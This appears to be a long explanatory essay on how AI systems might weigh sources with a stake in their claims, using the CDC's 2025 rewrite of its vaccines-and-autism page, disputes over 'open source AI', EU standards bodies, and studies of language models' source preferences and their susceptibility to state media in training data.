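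Auditors scrutinize the rest of an annual report much less. They don't audit "adjusted earnings", the figure that rose 12% in the earlier drug company example. American rules require the company to show how it got from its ordinary profit to the adjusted figure, so a system can find both in the same document. If the lawsuits were expensive enough, the audited profit may have fallen in the same year. When someone asks how the company did, a system should give the audited profit first, then the adjusted figure with an explanation of what it leaves out.

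## When governments and standards bodies have a stake in facts and definitions

The people in charge of governments and standards bodies often want the public to believe certain things, and no auditor checks what they put on their official websites. Readers can overlook this because these bodies rarely sell anything, which makes it natural to trust their documents more than a company's. In November 2025, for example, the US government rewrote an official page on one of the most studied questions in medicine, and the new version was seriously misleading.

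### The CDC's page on autism and vaccines

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, told parents for years that vaccines do not cause autism. In January 2017 its page on the subject was titled *Vaccines Do Not Cause Autism*. The agency took the same position in *Autism and Vaccines* in December 2020 and in the version dated December 30, 2024. On November 19, 2025, it replaced that text with a new version under the same title.

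| | December 2024 | After November 19, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Vaccines do not cause autism" | "Vaccines do not cause Autism*" |
| Main claim | Studies have found no link between autism and vaccines or their ingredients | The statement in the heading "is not an evidence-based claim" |
| Earlier research | Summarises studies and reviews that found no link | Health authorities have "ignored" studies that support a link |
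| Plans | Keep monitoring vaccine safety | Investigate how vaccines might cause autism |

The heading stayed, according to the asterisk's footnote, because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. The chair was Bill Cassidy, a Republican doctor. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, had needed Cassidy's support to become health secretary. According to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, Kennedy had promised Cassidy not to remove such statements from the CDC's website.

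CDC officials told CBS News (*CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*) that political appointees at the health department, which oversees the CDC, had devised the new text, not the agency's scientists, and had instructed an employee in the acting director's office to post it. Experts at two of the agency's specialist centres had reviewed earlier changes. Kennedy later said he had personally ordered this one.

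The department defended the new page as a "common-sense update". Its spokesman, Andrew Nixon, argued that studies had "not definitively ruled out potential associations" and that public health agencies had dismissed some research on how vaccines might cause autism. The page appeals to the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure that the information they publish is objective and useful. It also accuses the CDC of making the old statement "to prevent vaccine hesitancy".

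### What the new page left out

The department was right about one narrow point. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on medical evidence, concluded in 2012 that the evidence was "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A federal review in 2021 found no new studies on the question. The old heading covered all vaccines, so it went further than the findings of those two reviews.

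But a shortage of studies on one vaccine is no reason to suspect it, and "not ruled out" would be true of any vaccine. Suppose a study of a million children finds autism equally common with and without a vaccine, give or take 2%. That result doesn't rule out a 1% increase. A larger study would narrow the margin but never bring it to zero, so the department could keep using the same sentence however much evidence accumulated.

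The new page also omits evidence that the old one cited. In a 2013 study, CDC researchers added up the antigens (the substances in vaccines that prompt an immune response) that children had received in their first two years, and found the same total in children with and without autism. The study is directly relevant because the new page suggests that the number of vaccines given to infants might explain the rise in autism. The new page also leaves out a 2004 review that favoured rejecting a link between autism and thimerosal (a mercury-based preservative), and nine studies since 2003, all conducted or funded by the CDC, that found no link between autism and vaccines containing it.

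The new page does mention a large Danish study, which found that aluminium in vaccines did not increase the risk of neurodevelopmental disorders. It then picks out one result from the study's supplementary tables, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome for each extra milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. If researchers compare enough subgroups and diagnoses, a few will show a higher risk by chance, so one such result is weak evidence against the study's main finding.

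The page includes a concession that official reviews found strong evidence of no association between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. An attack on the studies behind those reviews follows immediately, but the concession is still notable because it goes against Kennedy's own view. The 1998 study that started the scare, which was also about MMR, proved to be fraudulent. Since then, according to the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, independent researchers in seven countries have carried out more than 40 high-quality studies of vaccines and autism, involving over 5.6 million people.

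### Stakes on both sides

Kennedy had promoted the idea of a link between vaccines and autism for years and founded Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that celebrated the CDC's new page. Eric Fombonne, a retired psychiatry professor who studies autism, also alleged a hidden conflict of interest. He told The Transmitter that the page drew attention to aluminium while Kennedy and others were involved in litigation over it (*Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*, 2025).

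Some of the critics have stakes too. Paul Offit, who told CIDRAP News that the agency had become a "propaganda machine", co-invented a rotavirus vaccine, and rotavirus vaccines are among those the page questions. The old CDC also had a motive to reassure parents, because it wanted them to vaccinate their children.

An AI system that judged sources only by who gains would therefore discount everyone. It can better distinguish between the sides by estimating how likely each was to make its claim if the claim were false. Kennedy's department would probably have published the new page whether or not vaccines cause autism, because he already believed that they do and the agency's scientists had no say, so the page should barely change the system's estimate. The old position agreed with the findings of researchers in other countries, who didn't answer to the CDC and could have built their reputations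 by disproving that position.

### How states and doctors responded

Massachusetts health officials started replacing CDC links on their website with links to other sources. "We're going page by page, link by link," Robbie Goldstein, the state's public health commissioner and a former CDC official, told WBUR (*Mass. officials rebuke 'dangerous' vaccine misinformation added to CDC website*). The state's medical society and the American Academy of Pediatrics both restated that research had found no link between vaccines and autism. Cassidy wrote that any statement that vaccines are unsafe or cause autism is "wrong, irresponsible, and actively makes Americans sicker".

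Autism researchers disagreed about how much of the CDC's information could still be trusted. Maureen Durkin, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told The Transmitter that most of the agency's other information on autism was still accurate and helpful. David Mandell, of the University of Pennsylvania, thought the public could no longer trust what the agency put out, though it still employed excellent scientists. Fombonne said he would accept the agency's findings only if it committed to its analyses in advance and released all the data and code.

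Durkin's approach is probably better for an AI system because it judges each page separately. A method such as DREAM's, which scores whole websites, would give the old and new versions the same 9 or 10 out of 10. Blocking the CDC's whole website would be nearly as crude, since it would discard sound information along with the bad page.

In July 2026, after the CDC changed the page's statement on autism again, Cassidy said he would support Erica Schwartz, the president's choice to lead the agency. But *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported that the updated page still described "vaccines do not cause autism" as a claim without an evidence base. The Senate had confirmed Schwartz by early August, when the agency had lacked a full-time leader for almost a year, according to *Trump CDC pick Erica Schwartz confirmed to lead nation's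 top public health agency* (Cameron).

The new page also promised updates from a government assessment of the causes of autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that this research had produced no evidence of a link with vaccines by mid-August. By then, President Trump had ordered changes to childhood vaccination anyway and publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism.

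### "What does the CDC say?" and "Is it true?"

If a user asks what the CDC says about vaccines and autism, the CDC's page is the best possible source, because the agency's official position is whatever it publishes. An AI system should report that position accurately, with the date, and mention the asterisk on the page's heading. A system that extracted only the heading would report that the CDC says vaccines do not cause autism, which is nearly the opposite of the text below it.

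Whether vaccines cause autism is a question about the wider world, so the CDC can't settle it by publishing a page. If a parent asks, a good answer is that they do not, and that many large studies have found no link. The system can then add that the CDC's page has suggested otherwise since November 2025, and that political appointees changed it without involving the agency's scientists. Otherwise, a parent who later finds the page might conclude that the system is out of date.

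The difference matters because many people are unsure. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty on Vaccines and Autism* (2025) describes an April 2025 poll in which 63% of American adults had heard the claim that the MMR vaccine had been proven to cause autism. Fewer than 5% thought it was definitely true, but most chose "probably true" or "probably false". An accurate quotation from an official page could easily sway someone in that group. Parents who believed false claims about vaccines were twice as likely to delay or skip vaccinations.

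A government can influence AI answers by editing a page that AI systems already treat as reliable, which is much easier than filling the web with state media or issuing orders about what models may say. A model trained mostly on text from before November 2025 would have learned the CDC's old position. If it were then instructed to search and put official documents first, it would find the new page and might abandon a correct answer.

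Whether this has happened is unknown. No published test seems to have compared how chatbots or search engines answered questions about vaccines and autism before and after the change.

### Official answers as the yardstick for AI

Official bodies also influence AI systems indirectly, because people use their documents to decide which tasks suit an AI tool and whether its answers are correct.

The CDC's *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health* advises state and local health agencies, including Massachusetts's health department, on AI tools that search the web and write reports. It recommends these tools for projects that use open sources, such as CDC publications, state laws, news articles and public dashboards. It also tells agencies to have a qualified person verify the sources, facts and conclusions. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover what the reviewer should do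 when a CDC publication is the problem.

Benchmarks give official documents a more direct role. In *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines. They drew 918 of the 1,340 English questions from health authorities and the other 422 from peer-reviewed research. All 546 Spanish and Chinese questions also came from authorities, so official bodies supplied about 78% of the test. An answer counted as correct if it matched the option the researchers chose in advance. On average, the models got 86% right in English, 84% in Spanish and 80% in Chinese.

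Official sources were the right choice for much of this test. About 42% of the questions were about doses and recommendations, and a health authority's schedule is the definitive source for how many doses it recommends. Chen and colleagues also checked their answers against peer-reviewed work. They ran the models in October 2024 and July 2025, before the CDC rewrote its page.

Updating such a test could introduce errors. The models did best on questions about common misconceptions, answering 93% correctly. If the answers to those questions came from the CDC's current page, the test could score a model that called the link between vaccines and autism an open question above one that denied any link. A developer who then trained a model to score well would be teaching it that the question is open.

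Chen and colleagues suggest that vaccine chatbots retrieve local official guidelines, which developers would refresh regularly. Of the 150 wrong answers they examined, nearly half were too general, and about another third misapplied rules, such as those on age or the gap between doses. Retrieving guidelines should help with doses, but a chatbot that refreshed everything from official pages would also have picked up the new text on autism.

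Siebielec and Raciborski (2026), in *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, took all 90 of their multiple-choice questions from a government website. The four chatbots they tested in March 2026 answered between 86% (ChatGPT) and 98% (Gemini) of the questions correctly. These scores are good evidence of accuracy only where the website is accurate, and a chatbot that correctly disagreed with it would have scored lower.

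### What counts as open source AI

Organizations can also have a stake in what a word means. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that has maintained the usual definition of open source software since 1998, published a definition of open source AI. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, change and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must release the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the code, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

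Meta was already calling its Llama models open source, but they did not meet the Initiative's definition. Anyone could download the weights, but Meta did not describe the training data in the detail the definition required. Its licence also banned some uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Meta disagreed with the definition and said there was no single one for open source AI, because older software definitions did not fit the complexity of modern models.

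Both sides had a stake. The label earns goodwill from programmers, and it can have legal value because the European Union's AI Act exempts open source models from some paperwork unless they are among the most powerful. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also written that open models would keep the company from depending on a competitor's closed system. The Initiative has influence only as long as people accept its definitions, and it takes money from technology companies, including some of Meta's rivals.

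Their arguments are worth considering separately from those stakes. The Initiative argues that people can't properly study or change a model without knowing what went into it, and that the term "open source" stops being useful to programmers if products with that label can restrict who uses them. Meta's supporters can reply that the weights are enough for most people who want to run or adapt a model, and that disclosing training data invites lawsuits. Some free software advocates criticised the Initiative for not requiring developers to release the data itself.

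European law uses yet another definition:

| | Open Source Initiative | EU exemption | Meta's use of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Required | Required | Required |
| Detailed account of the training data | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Special permission for companies with very many users | Not allowed | Not allowed, according to the European Commission's guidelines | Allowed |

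Each definition is binding only within a particular scheme and doesn't change what Llama's licence allows. The Initiative decides which systems meet its own definition, but it doesn't own the words "open source" and can't stop Meta from using them. The Commission's guidelines affect who gets the exemption, though European courts make the final decision on what the law means.

Meta and the Open Source Initiative disagree about whether Llama is open source, so an AI system that relies on the most official page it finds could get either answer. It should say that Meta calls the model open source and explain why the Initiative's definition excludes it. If the user is asking because she wants to know whether her company may use Llama, the system should read the licence.

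### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Some definitions have much more legal force. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, gave this work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

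A January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, found that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Almost a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google.

The Observatory is an interested party too, since evidence of corporate influence supports its campaigns. That interest gives little reason to doubt its count of where people work, but more reason to be careful about what the count means. The count doesn't show that any company weakened a particular rule. Consultants also work for different kinds of clients, so including them in the corporate total is a judgment call.

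Defenders of the process can point out that companies know how these systems work, and that a standard written without them might be impossible to apply. National standards bodies comment and vote on the drafts, the EU helps fund consumer groups and trade unions that take part, and the Commission can decline to endorse the result. These safeguards are real, but the work takes years of meetings, and a large technology company can pay for its staff to attend far more easily than a small charity can.

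Suppose the finished standard lets a company test its hiring software against an employer's past decisions. Software that passed would meet the standard even if outside critics objected. A rejected applicant could still argue that the past decisions were unfair and that the software had learned to copy them. An AI system should therefore cite the standard when a user asks whether the software complies with it, but look for independent tests when the user asks whether the software is fair.

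### The case for trusting official sources anyway

The CDC's page is a striking failure partly because official health information is usually much better. According to CIDRAP News, people around the world respected the agency for nearly 80 years for its evidence-based leadership. A system that learned from this case to distrust every government page would probably give worse answers overall.

Public bodies also run regular surveys that private researchers would struggle to repeat every few years. The CDC runs a monitoring network that estimates how many American children have autism, and its pages put the figure at about 1 in 68 in 2017 and 1 in 54 in 2020. The CDC's new page presents the rise in autism alongside the rise in the number of vaccines, but greater awareness and changes in diagnosis appear to explain much of the increase. An AI system can use the agency's counts without accepting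 what its political leaders suggest about the cause.

Procedure is another reason for trust, because a single official can't easily put a personal belief on a page that specialists have to approve first. That protection failed at the CDC because political appointees bypassed it, and reporters found this out within a day. Public accountability worked less well. Kennedy had to answer to a senator, who got an asterisk added and, eight months later, some edits, but the main claim remained after both changes.

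These reasons support trusting an official page unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, much as American judges treat public records. An AI system could check who wrote the page, whether the usual experts took part, and whether a change of position followed new research. It would often have to look beyond the page for these answers. The CDC explained in a footnote why the old heading was still there, but readers had to learn from the news that the agency's scientists had not written the text beneath it.

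## Which sources language models trust by default

Language models give extra weight to official sources even when nobody tells them to. If two documents disagree and one carries the name of a government office, the name alone makes most models more likely to repeat what that document says. Writing "prefer official documents" in a system prompt therefore strengthens an existing tendency, which developers have to overcome if they want independent accounts to come first.

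### An invented registry against an invented user

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measured this habit using invented sources. The study gave 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, pairs of tables about made-up people, buildings and products. The tables in each pair differed in one detail. In one pair, the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 14 August 1987, and a social media user called @AthleticRecess3286 gave it as 15 October 1986. The model had to pick one. Because Kim is fictional, it couldn't have learned the answer in training, and neither date was more plausible than the other.

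The researchers then compared how the model answered with and without the sources' names:

Source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | sources not named)

P(A) is the probability that the model picks answer A. If A is the registry's date, and P(A) is 50% when the tables have no labels and 65% when they do, the model's preference for the registry over the user is 15 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs, showing each pair in both orders because many models favour a table for its position.

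All 13 models preferred a claim with a named source to one marked "No source available". When both claims had a source, the models' combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article IDs, so it wasn't just a reaction to large numbers. A source's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

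The ranking held for most models when they could also answer "Can't be answered". Most of them rarely chose that option, although they had too little information to settle the conflict. A system that behaved this way with a real user would give the registry's date and might never mention that another source disagreed.

Preferring the registry is reasonable in this example, since registries exist to record births and have little to gain from a wrong date. But an invented registry has no past errors or known stake, so the experiment can't show whether the models would trust it less on a question where it had something to hide, such as how many birth records it lost last year. Schuster and colleagues don't recommend the ranking they found. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but point out that outside interests can lobby and capture institutions, and that no ranking suits every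 context.

### Repetition can reverse the ranking

The preference for government sources is also easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues again set a government office against social media users, but this time gave the users' claim extra support in three ways.

| How the users' claim appears | Average change in preference | Which claim the models then favour |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points | The users' |
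| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points | The user's |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 points | The government's |

When one table carried two users' names, the models mostly ignored the second user, who should have added some weight. But they changed their answer when one user's table appeared twice, although the second copy added no evidence. They also usually favored a repeated claim with no source over a claim with a named source.

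A company that makes the same claim in several of its documents could benefit from this if a search returns them all. But the tables in the experiment were exact copies, and real documents usually differ in wording.

Schuster and colleagues found a partial remedy using Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models they studied. They trained a copy of the model to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. This goal made up 80% of the training score, and keeping the model's other answers the same made up the remaining 20%. The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the government offices and social media users in the tests were new to the model.

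The researchers tested the training together with an instruction to assess each source's credibility. Repeating an unattributed claim had shifted the original model's preference by 45.9 points when the other claim came from a government office. With the training and instruction, that shift fell by 79.2%, to 9.6 points. The model's original preference for the government office fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, so it kept 72.5% of that preference. When social media users made the repeated claim, the shift fell by 78.3%, from 33.2 points to 7.2.

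These are large improvements, but they come from one small model answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have worked just as well in this experiment. The training also preserves the model's original ranking of sources. If a government office is wrong and a private individual is right, a model that resists repetition will still tend to choose the office's answer.

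### Real publishers and shops

Models have learned something about the histories of real sources. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 mostly small models pairs of news stories, research papers or products with essentially the same content but different source names, and asked them to choose the better one in each pair. The larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed with one another. Among news outlets, CNN and the BBC ranked high and Fox News ranked low.

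In a second test, Khan and colleagues collected articles on 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that pairs coverage from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They asked each model to pick the best of three articles on each event, then swapped the outlets' names and asked again. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and right-leaning articles did better when they carried the name of one of those outlets.

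The preferences also depended on the subject. Models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health, but only 19% when it was about computer vision. They chose the electronics chain Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. Varying trust by subject is more sensible than giving each website a fixed score, as DREAM does. But a model that adjusts only for a source's expertise, and not for its interests, would trust a manufacturer most on its own product, where the manufacturer has most to gain.

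Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested models' source preferences in live web searches, where documents differ in quality as well as origin. Twelve models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, searched for products, hotels and research papers in response to 4,822 requests. Another model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. Song and colleagues then compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, reordering them so that each appeared at every position in the list.

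From these comparisons they gave each website a rating, β, with 0 for an average site, and converted it into a preference score:

τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν × e^(β/2))

Here ν reflects how often a model selects both results or neither. If β is 0.5 and ν is 2, τ is about 0.12, so the model selects that website's results about 12 percentage points more often than an average site's. The table gives the range of scores across the 12 models for some well-known sites.

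| Search | Website | What it does | Preference score, in points | Most models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Walmart | Sells products | +11 to +25 | Prefer it |
| Products | Amazon | Sells products and hosts other sellers | −6 to +27 | Prefer it |
| Products | New York Times | Publishes news and product reviews | −17 to +3 | Neutral |
| Products | Reddit | Hosts users' posts | −37 to −13 | Avoid it |
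| Hotels | Booking.com | Takes commission on bookings | +6 to +21 | Prefer it |
| Hotels | Marriott | Runs hotels | −17 to +4 | Neutral |
| Hotels | Rick Steves | Publishes travel guides and sells tours | −44 to −18 | Avoid it |

Several of the preferred sites make money from the user's choice, and the models showed no sign of favouring sites with less at stake. That isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who wants to buy a product eventually needs a shop, so a Walmart page can be more useful than a Reddit discussion. The models also could see only titles, short extracts and web addresses, so they had more reason to rely on a site's name than a system that reads whole documents would have.

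### When the worse result wins

A learned preference for certain sites would do little harm if it only broke ties, so Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the model selected only one of the two. The model typically selected the worse result 68% of the time when that result came from a preferred site and the better one came from a site the model avoided. The figure was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral.

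The 68% probably overstates the effect of the name itself, because pages on different sites also differ in ways that a list of requirements doesn't capture. A stricter test kept each result's title and text the same and swapped only the displayed sources. Depending on the model, the same product did 19 to 65 points better with a preferred source than with an avoided one. The effect was smaller for research papers (9 to 21 points) and hotels (3 to 24 points). For hotels, it was too small to be statistically clear in three models.

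Most of the effect came from the web address. Song and colleagues hid all signs of the source in the search results and then restored them in stages. In nine of the 11 models they tested this way, the address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change. This could help an impersonator with a convincing address. Khan and colleagues found a related weakness, which is that a model's preference for a source can depend partly on which name is used for it. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its social media handle, @apfactcheck.

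### How training can create a preference

Websites with better results tended to get higher preference scores, so models may have learned a rule of thumb that is often right. Song and colleagues tested this explanation by training three models to choose between products from invented shops such as Kelto and Varnis. In one version of the training data, Kelto's product was better in 80% of the pairs.

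After training the models on 5,000 examples, the researchers offered them pairs of products that met the user's requirements equally well. The models chose the product from the shop favoured in training 70% to 75% of the time. When that shop had offered the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. With an even split, they chose it about half the time. The training rewarded only the choice of better products and included no instruction to trust a shop.

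Official sources could gain a similar advantage. Government pages are right about most of the things people look up, such as tax deadlines and vaccine doses. A model rewarded for correct answers could learn to trust the government's name, and then also trust government pages about matters in which officials have a stake. Nobody has shown that this is how models came to prefer government sources, but the experiment makes it plausible.

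The same method can weaken a preference. All three models initially chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally good. Training them on examples in which Amazon had the better product half the time lowered this to 50% to 52%.

### Instructions change some preferences and not others

Telling a model to be fair does very little, though changing a prompt is much easier than retraining a model. Khan and colleagues told models to ignore preconceived notions about news sources and judge only the quality of the articles. The models' choices hardly changed, and some models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets even more. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess credibility and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the repetition effect, but only the largest Llama model returned to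 its original ranking of sources.

Specific instructions work better. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to choose Amazon sellers by price, it picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. Even without special instructions, the models gave more weight to price and ratings than Amazon does when it chooses a default seller. Amazon's method strongly favours goods that Amazon sells or ships. A model's default behaviour can therefore serve the buyer better than a ranking designed by an interested party.

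Song and colleagues noticed that when a price was missing, models sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop by saying that it usually had low prices. They tried three ways to correct this in five models:

| Change | Effect on how often the model chose the preferred shop |
|---|---|
| Tell the model that the web address has nothing to do with the price | −1 to +1 point |
| Tell the model that the other shop is usually cheap | −7 to −23 points |
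| Add the same suitable price to both products | −3 to −28 points |

The second change replaces one assumption with another, which may be false. It also requires the developer to know in advance which shop the model avoids. Supplying the missing fact is better when it is available. For an official document, the missing fact is often the evidence behind a claim. A model that trusts regulators might assume that a sentence on an approved drug label rests on a trial, as doctors could easily have assumed about OxyContin's label. Fetching the trial, or reporting that the search found none, would make that assumption less likely.

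None of the three papers tested an instruction to prefer independent sources or to allow for a source's interests. Their results suggest that a vague instruction of this kind would do little, and that a developer should test any instruction like this before relying on it.

Asking a model which sources it trusts isn't an adequate test. Schuster and colleagues compared what models said about credibility with how they resolved conflicts, in 195 combinations of model and source type. The stated preference usually matched the direction of the model's behaviour but was stronger. In 38 combinations, it was clearly the reverse.

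### What Claude cites on health

These experiments control the choice of sources, so they can't show what people normally see. Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in Claude AI Health Citations*, put 3,172 common health questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February 2026 and analysed 10,038 of the citations it gave.

| Type of source | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 36.5% |
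| Government | 31.6% |
| Professional associations and advocacy groups | 28.4% |
| Commercial health sites | 2.2% |
| Encyclopaedias, journals and news | 1.3% |

Jacques and colleagues classed everything except the commercial sites as established institutions, which made up 97.8% of the total. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, received almost a quarter of the citations. Peer-reviewed journals received only 0.4%, so Claude mostly cited institutions' summaries of research rather than the research itself. Governments received nearly a third of citations, so a change like the one to the CDC's vaccine page could affect many answers.

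An established institution can still have an interest in the answer. Hospitals earn money from treatment, and some patient advocacy groups take money from drug companies. This makes no difference for most questions, such as what causes hiccups, but it could matter when a patient asks whether she needs an operation and the source is a hospital that performs it. The categories describe what kind of organization published a page, so they can't show how often Claude cited an organization with an interest in the answer.

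About 86% of the commercial pages that Claude cited carried a statement that a medical professional had reviewed them, compared with 45% of the medical institutions' pages and 14% of the government pages. Institutions may therefore get cited for their names, while commercial sites have to show signs of quality. But the audit didn't examine the commercial pages that Claude didn't cite, which may have carried the same statements.

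It is also unclear how much of the pattern comes from the model and how much from the search index. Jacques and colleagues had found that ChatGPT sometimes cited the websites of individual medical practices. Claude never did, and they suggest that the systems' different search engines may be part of the reason. That would fit the finding that ChatGPT's citations change with its retrieval pipeline. However, their description of the Claude audit doesn't mention turning on web search. If Claude wrote the links from memory, the search index didn't affect the result. Writing links from memory might also help explain why 296 of the roughly 840 links they sampled for closer study were broken.

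### State media in the training data

A model can also absorb an interested party's account without ever seeing the party's name. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, a paper in *Nature*, traced how this happens with text from the Chinese government. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's ideas and carries approved news. They then ran six studies:

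1. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long passages that matched these articles. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.
2. They gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state's articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that they had seen this text in training.
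3. They gave Llama 2, an open-weight model with little Chinese in its training data, further training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 examples, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.
4. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions about China in Chinese and in English. The answers in Chinese were substantially more favourable.
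5. They repeated the comparison with questions that real users had asked, and found the same difference.
6. They compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the state had more control over the media, models described the government more favourably in that country's language.

The third study is the best evidence that the scripted text itself has an effect. Waight and colleagues trained copies of the model on the scripted articles, on other state-controlled news about similar events, and on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles did so most. The language comparisons are weaker evidence on their own, because people who write in Chinese may describe China more warmly for reasons unrelated to state scripts. The comparison between countries shows only a correlation. Waight and colleagues accept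 that each study could have other explanations, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all six. Some of the models are old, but the researchers repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with the newest models available at publication and got similar results.

Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news website. On the other sites, neither a model nor a developer could easily detect that the text came from the state. Ranking sources at the search stage can't undo this, and removing every known government and news site from the training data would miss most of the copies.

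An AI system could check a political answer by answering the same question in a second language and reporting any difference. A person who reads only Chinese can't easily do this herself, and if the answer comes from the model's training, it may not cite a source she could question.

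## Whether models can discount for a speaker's motive

A developer could tell a model to believe each claim only as far as the speaker's motives justify, but this won't help if the model can't judge motives or judges them well only when prompted to. Wu and colleagues tested this with two experiments psychologists designed for people, then with real adverts.

### Advice, spying and paid recommendations

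In the first experiment, two players looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated the difference between the number of blue and the number of yellow. The first player had easy pictures, and the second had hard ones with the same answers. Before giving a final answer, the second player saw a number from the first. Sometimes this was advice, which the first player could choose freely, and sometimes it was the first player's real answer, which the second had "spied". In some games, both players won if either was right. In others, only the player with more correct answers won, so the first player had a reason to give bad advice.

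Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their answers further towards another player's answer when they had spied on it than towards advice from that player. A rival may lie in his advice but has no reason to falsify his own answer. Courts trust a company's ledger more than a statement it prepared for trial for much the same reason. The models also moved further when the players were cooperating. However, they relied more on both advice and spied answers when they reasoned step by step. In three of four cases, they then moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number, whereas people had moved 34% for advice and 37% for spied answers.

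The second experiment was the test described earlier, in which strangers, friends and partners recommend products for bonuses of different sizes. Each model rated the product after each of 16 recommendations. In separate conversations, it rated how trustworthy each speaker was and how attractive each bonus would be. Wu and colleagues put the trust and bonus ratings into the vigilance formula and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the model's product ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relationship.

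| Model | Type | Correlation with the formula | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Large | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Large | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Large | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Large | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Small | 0.61 | 0.70 |
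| Llama 3.2-3B | Small | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3-4B | Small | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The large models did very well. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did worse, although Wu and colleagues ran them only ten times in each setting, compared with 40 or more for the others. DeepSeek-R1's average combines very different results from two roles. Its correlation with the formula was 0.79 when it chose for itself, but −0.14 when it advised a user, as AI search tools nearly always do. In that advising role, it took no sensible account of who was speaking or what they would earn.

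### Three hundred adverts

In their third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 random sponsored segments from YouTube videos, for products such as the privacy service NordVPN. They removed the brand names so that prior knowledge of the brands wouldn't affect the ratings. They then had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rate each product's quality, how much the channel gained from the deal and how trustworthy the channel was, using four versions of the prompt for each model. The correlations with the formula ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

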